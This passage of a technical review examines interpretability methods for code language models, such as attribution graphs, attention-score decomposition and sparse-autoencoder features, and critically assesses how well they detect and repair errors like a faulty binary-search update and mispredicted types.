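- **Connections:** the number and strength of the edges, whether the graph falls into separate pieces, how many of the shortest paths run through a single node, and the distance from the input to the output.

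One of the connection measures is density, the share of possible edges that exist. A graph with 100 nodes has 9,900 possible directed edges, so 495 edges give a density of 0.05.

A classifier made of many small decision trees then used these numbers to predict whether the line was correct. The table gives AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance. The baselines are scores based on signals such as the model's confidence in its tokens or how its vectors change from layer to layer.

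| Tested on | Best baseline | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 51.4 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| Java | 57.5 | 62.2 | 68.1 | 58.7 |
| C++ | 59.1 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 72.2 |

Within one language, the graphs separate correct from incorrect lines much better than the baselines do. But the comparison favours the graphs, because their classifier was trained on labelled lines and most of the baselines use no labels. A probe trained on ordinary residual vectors would show whether the graphs add anything.

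The classifier would also work poorly as a warning system. To catch 95% of the incorrect Python lines, it has to flag 78% of the correct ones. For 1,000 lines with the whole Python dataset's error rate of 18.4%, it would produce about 175 justified warnings and 635 false ones.

The classifiers lose most of their advantage when they are tested on a language they weren't trained on. He et al. call the signals universal because the transferred classifiers always beat one baseline, the probability of the model's top token. They beat the best baseline for each language in five of six cases, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. The classifiers seem to have learned mainly what errors look like in one language.

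### One wrong line in a binary search

He and colleagues' main example is a function that searches a sorted list for a number. It should return the number's index, or the index where the number would belong. The model wrote:

```python
def search_insert(nums, target):
    low, high = 0, len(nums) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if nums[mid] == target:
            return mid
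        elif nums[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid
    return low
```

The error is `high = mid`. With the list `[3]` and the target 1, all three variables start at 0. Since 3 is greater than 1, the program sets `high` to 0 again, and the loop never ends. With `high = mid - 1`, `high` becomes −1, the loop stops, and the function correctly returns 0.

The classifier flagged this line, but its training labels are badly suited to locating errors. He and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the labels, with instructions to mark as wrong any line that violates the task and every line after it. Under this rule, the last line, `return low`, also counts as wrong, although it needs no change.

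The rule also means that later lines are labelled wrong more often. Their graphs usually have more active features as well, because more text comes before them. The number of active features is one of the classifier's inputs, and it differed moderately between correct and incorrect lines, so the classifier may partly be detecting how far down the program a line is. This would also fit the rise in AUROC from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. A baseline that used only the line number would test this explanation. Comparing each program's first wrong line with the correct lines just before it would be a fairer test of whether the graphs locate errors.

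To repair the function, He and colleagues examined the graph for `high = mid` and found a transcoder feature in the middle layers that contributed to the error. They interpreted it as a "greedy matching" heuristic that overrode the exact arithmetic. When they set this feature to zero and ran the model again, it wrote `high = mid - 1` and completed the function correctly.

This shows that the feature affected the choice in this program. It is weaker evidence for the interpretation, because the whole repair depends on whether a line break or a minus sign follows `mid`. If the two were almost equally likely, many small disturbances could have changed the outcome, including ones unrelated to matching. Setting other features of similar strength to zero would show how unusual this feature's effect is. He and colleagues mention further repairs made by strengthening features related to variable binding,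 but they give no success rate, so the evidence for repair consists of individual examples.

### Explaining why a head attends

The line `high = mid` is correct in another common version of binary search, which starts `high` at `len(nums)` and loops while `low < high`. The model may have mixed up the two versions, perhaps because no head brought enough information from the `<=` to the end of the line. The graphs from He and colleagues can't explain such a failure, because they treat attention weights as given. In the earlier example, if the head's attention weight were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the edge from `<=` would shrink from 0.6 to 0.12, but the graph wouldn't show why the weight was lower.

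Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a way to fill this gap. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites the residual vectors behind a query and a key as sums of features, the head's score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

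Feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$ at the attending position, and feature $j$ is active with strength $b_j$ at the position it might attend to. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

Consider again a program with `x = 7`, `y = 2` and a later `x`, with invented numbers. At the later `x`, "the name is x" has an activation of 2 and "a value is needed" has an activation of 1. At the `7`, "assigned to x" has an activation of 2 and "digit" has an activation of 1. If the head's matrices give the two name features a strength of 1.0, the "value" and "digit" pair 0.5, and all other pairs zero, the score is

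$$2 \times 2 \times 1.0 + 1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 4.5$$

The `2` in `y = 2` is also a digit but isn't assigned to `x`, so it scores only 0.5. The "digit" term raises both scores equally, so the matching name explains the whole difference between them. The method is limited because it explains each score separately, while the attention weights depend on how the scores at all positions compare. Kamath and colleagues therefore still have to look for the important differences by hand.

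Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, which restores the link to individual heads. This is impractical with transcoders alone, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that contributions through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

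One example from Kamath and colleagues concerns judgements of correctness. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 without computing the result first.

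A code model might check a line similarly, for instance by testing whether an update fits the loop condition. But the published examples are short questions and sentences, and the heads evaluate a statement already in the prompt. Applying the method to the end of `high = mid` would show whether any head compares this update with the `<=` in the loop condition.

### Predicting failure before the code exists

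In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for single features, rather than a whole graph, that distinguish success from failure. They gave Gemma-2-2b problems from MBPP, each with a description and three test cases, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. They took the residual vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and searched the sparse autoencoder features of all 26 layers. They used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and strengths, and the rest for testing.

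To predict errors, they chose the feature whose average activation differed most reliably between failed and successful attempts. It has an F-score of 0.821, which Tahimic and Cheng regard as reliable error detection. But most of the model's programs fail, so a rule that always answers "incorrect" does equally well (the fourth column is calculated from the second):

| Model | Programs that pass | F-score of the feature | F-score of always answering "incorrect" |
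|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 29.9% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 38.4% | 0.772 | 0.762 |

The feature catches 98.5% of the failures because it flags almost everything, including about 97% of the programs that pass. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of failures, is about 0.6, so it weakly predicts whether a program will pass, possibly because it responds to how difficult or unusual the problem looks. It can't locate an error, because Tahimic and Cheng read the feature before the model has written any code.

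They also report that the best feature for predicting correct code has a lower F-score, only 0.504. Much of this gap comes from the same imbalance. Always answering "correct" would score 0.460, so this feature beats a constant answer by more than the error feature does.

### Steering whole programs

For the repair experiment, Tahimic and Cheng chose another feature, from layer 16, that was active more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, by 22 percentage points. Adding its direction to the residual stream with a coefficient of 29 fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs. In one case, a function meant to count the characters in a string had returned zero for each of them, and the steered model wrote a proper counting loop. But the same change broke 14.66% of the correct programs. On 1,000 problems with an initial pass rate of 29.9%, it would fix about 28 programs and break about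 44, lowering the pass rate to 28.3%.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. This would hardly help at the feature's current threshold, because it also flags nearly all correct programs.

They then removed the steering direction from the model's weights, as Vasson and colleagues did with features for variable roles. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while removing a control feature unrelated to correctness broke 19.0%. However, the broken outputs were mostly comments or empty text, and the tokens the direction promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment marks, so it may be necessary for writing any code, correct or not. Removing the corresponding direction for incorrect code fixed 2.2% of errors, fewer than the 5.5% for the control, and adding it made the model repeat the character `8`.

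### Repairing mistaken types

Steering worked much better on a narrower task in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025). The model fills in a missing type, such as `str` for the argument `s` of a function that tests for palindromes. The prompt shows the rest of the function first, so the model can use it at the final position despite the causal mask.

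Lucchetti and Guha started with real Python and TypeScript programs in which a model predicted the correct type. They then renamed variables or types, or removed other type annotations, until the model predicted the wrong one. These edits don't change the correct type, except for its name if that type was renamed. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model made up.

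For each layer $\ell$, the steering vector is the average difference between the original programs $p^+$ and the edited ones $p^-$ at the last position before the type:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)\in D}\big(A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-)\big)$$

Adding these vectors to five neighbouring layers corrected 50–60% of errors in TypeScript when the programs contained all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when only types had been renamed. None of the test programs were used to compute the vectors. Results were similar across five models with one to seven billion parameters, and steering nearly always worked better than putting two solved examples in the prompt.

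An earlier version of the study, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact rates for two models. These are the errors corrected in StarCoderBase-7B, with a random vector for comparison:

| Edit | Python, steered | Python, random | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 20% | 11% | 26% | 9% |
| Remove annotations | 49% | 11% | 39% | 18% |
| Rename types | 84% | 7% | 69% | 7% |
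| All edits | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The vector clearly does more than a random disturbance would, but it helps much less with renamed variables. If the model relied on a name like `config` to predict `dict`, renaming removes that clue, and an average vector can't restore it. Some remaining errors are also mild. In the 2025 version, steering worked less well on wrong types that still passed the type checker, often because they were vague, such as `any`.

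Vectors computed from TypeScript also corrected type predictions in Python, and vice versa. In the later study, they worked nearly as well as vectors from the same language. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that models learn a robust mechanism for predicting types, shared by both languages, which fails to activate on edited programs. The repairs show that the models could often still reach the right type. But the original programs are ordinary code that most of these models saw in training, and the edited ones look unusual, so the vector may instead represent something like "this is normal code" and help the model ignore odd names.

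The design probably explains much of the difference from Tahimic and Cheng's 4.04%. The programs in each pair here differ only in the edits, so the subtraction largely cancels out the rest of the program, and the model has to correct only one type. Tahimic and Cheng compared successes and failures on different problems, and their direction had to fix whatever was wrong with a whole program.

The success rates also measure different things. Lucchetti and Guha's test sets contain only errors, so steering could raise the score but never lower it. Adding the same vectors to programs whose types the model already predicts correctly would show how many of those predictions become wrong. Most of the harm from Tahimic and Cheng's method came from making correct answers wrong.
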